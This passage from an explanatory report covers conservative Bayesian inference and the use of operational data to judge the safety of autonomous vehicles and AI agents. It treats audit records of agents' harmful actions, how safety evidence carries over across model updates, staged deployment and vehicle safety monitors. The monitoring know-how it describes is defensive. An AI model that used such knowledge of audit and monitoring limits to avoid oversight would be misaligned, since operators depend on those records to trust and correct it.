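CBI is conservative only if its model of the data is adequate. In *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, Popov (2026) compared a version of CBI that treats all driving as alike with a Bayesian model that distinguishes operating conditions, and the CBI version was sometimes more optimistic. This can happen with the overseas transfers, because a single overall rate hides a risk that grows when the mix of work changes. Popov's *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (2025) instead lets the accident rate vary with driving conditions.

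Salako and Muhammad (2026) reply in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that CBI would have been conservative if it had included the operating conditions. CBI's guarantee covers only priors that use the same evidence and statistical model. Their argument defends the mathematics, but an operator still has to know which conditions matter.

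In their own study, they find a similar problem with records that omit the type of failure. They consider a car's safety monitor, which can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. After about 900 billion correct decisions and one failure, an assessor who doesn't know the failure's type would need roughly 10 billion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. An assessor who knows the type, and also believes that neither type can be rarer than 1 in 10¹⁵, would need about 10 trillion more.

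If the second assessor sets a minimum only for the combined failure rate, no number of later successes can restore any confidence after a missed danger. The stated beliefs then allow a prior in which an acceptable monitor never misses a danger, and under that prior a single miss proves that the monitor is unacceptable. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why an agent's audit record should distinguish a data leak from a mistaken payment. A total count of harmful actions can make a calculation look cautious when it isn't. If the record doesn't give the types of failure, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and using the lowest.

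They also relax the assumption that outcomes are independent. If the assessor has any doubt about independence, the worst-case confidence rises at first as clean results accumulate, then falls towards zero. A very long clean run may mean only that conditions stayed easy. An agent that handles routine refunds for a year could build such a record without meeting a difficult case.

### After the agent or its work changes

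A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An audit record can support one claim in a safety case, but *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test results as evidence of reliability only for the software version that produced them. Salako and Muhammad similarly limit their results to periods between significant updates or changes of environment. An operator who audits 1,000 random actions a month needs 30 months to collect 30,000 clean audits, and few agents will run on the same model for that long.

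An old record can still support a claim about a new version if there is evidence that the new version is no worse. Suppose an operator is 95% confident that the old version's rate is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident that the new version is no worse, whatever the old rate was. The operator can then only be sure of at least 85.5% confidence (0.95 × 0.90) that the new version's rate is below 1 in 10,000. Starting from there and using CBI, the operator would need about 11,700 further clean audits to claim a rate below 1 in 5,000 with 95% confidence. An operator who started again from a flat prior would need 15,000. The old record therefore reduces the number of new audits by about a fifth, even though the new claim is only half as strict as the old one. The 90% confidence that the new version is no worse would itself need support from tests of the new version, given how often updates lowered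 scores in the study by Fan and colleagues.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies this kind of argument to a change of conditions. Some of the evidence from a car's clean winter record may still count in summer if weather and traffic data show that dangerous situations are less common then. The assessor assigns a probability to the new conditions being no worse, and CBI combines it with the driving record. An operator could make a similar case for moving an agent from large refunds to small ones, but not from small to large.

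Operating data can also guide how quickly deployment expands. Salako and Muhammad describe a method by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini called confidence bootstrapping, which links each stage of a vehicle's rollout to a conservative bound on the probability of operating without failure for a limited future period. Early stages involve little exposure because evidence is scarce, and each safe stage helps to justify a larger one.

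A flat prior shows how slowly this would go for an agent with no other evidence in its favour. After n clean audits, the probability that the next m actions are all harmless is

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

With a uniform prior, 30,000 clean audits imply a 95% chance of no harmful actions in the next 1,600, but only a 50% chance in the next 30,000. For each stage of deployment to have a 95% chance of being harmless, the operator could make it only about 5% as long as the clean record so far. Stronger prior evidence would allow longer stages.

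Other operating data are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues also modelled 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, the occasions when a human driver took over from the car. They found that forecasts corrected for past errors could help in planning tests, but warned against treating fewer disengagements as proof of greater safety. As a car improves, its drivers may trust it more and be slower to notice when they should take over. An agent's users could refuse less often for the same reason, so a safety case that relied on a fall in refusals would need audits to show that harm had fallen too.
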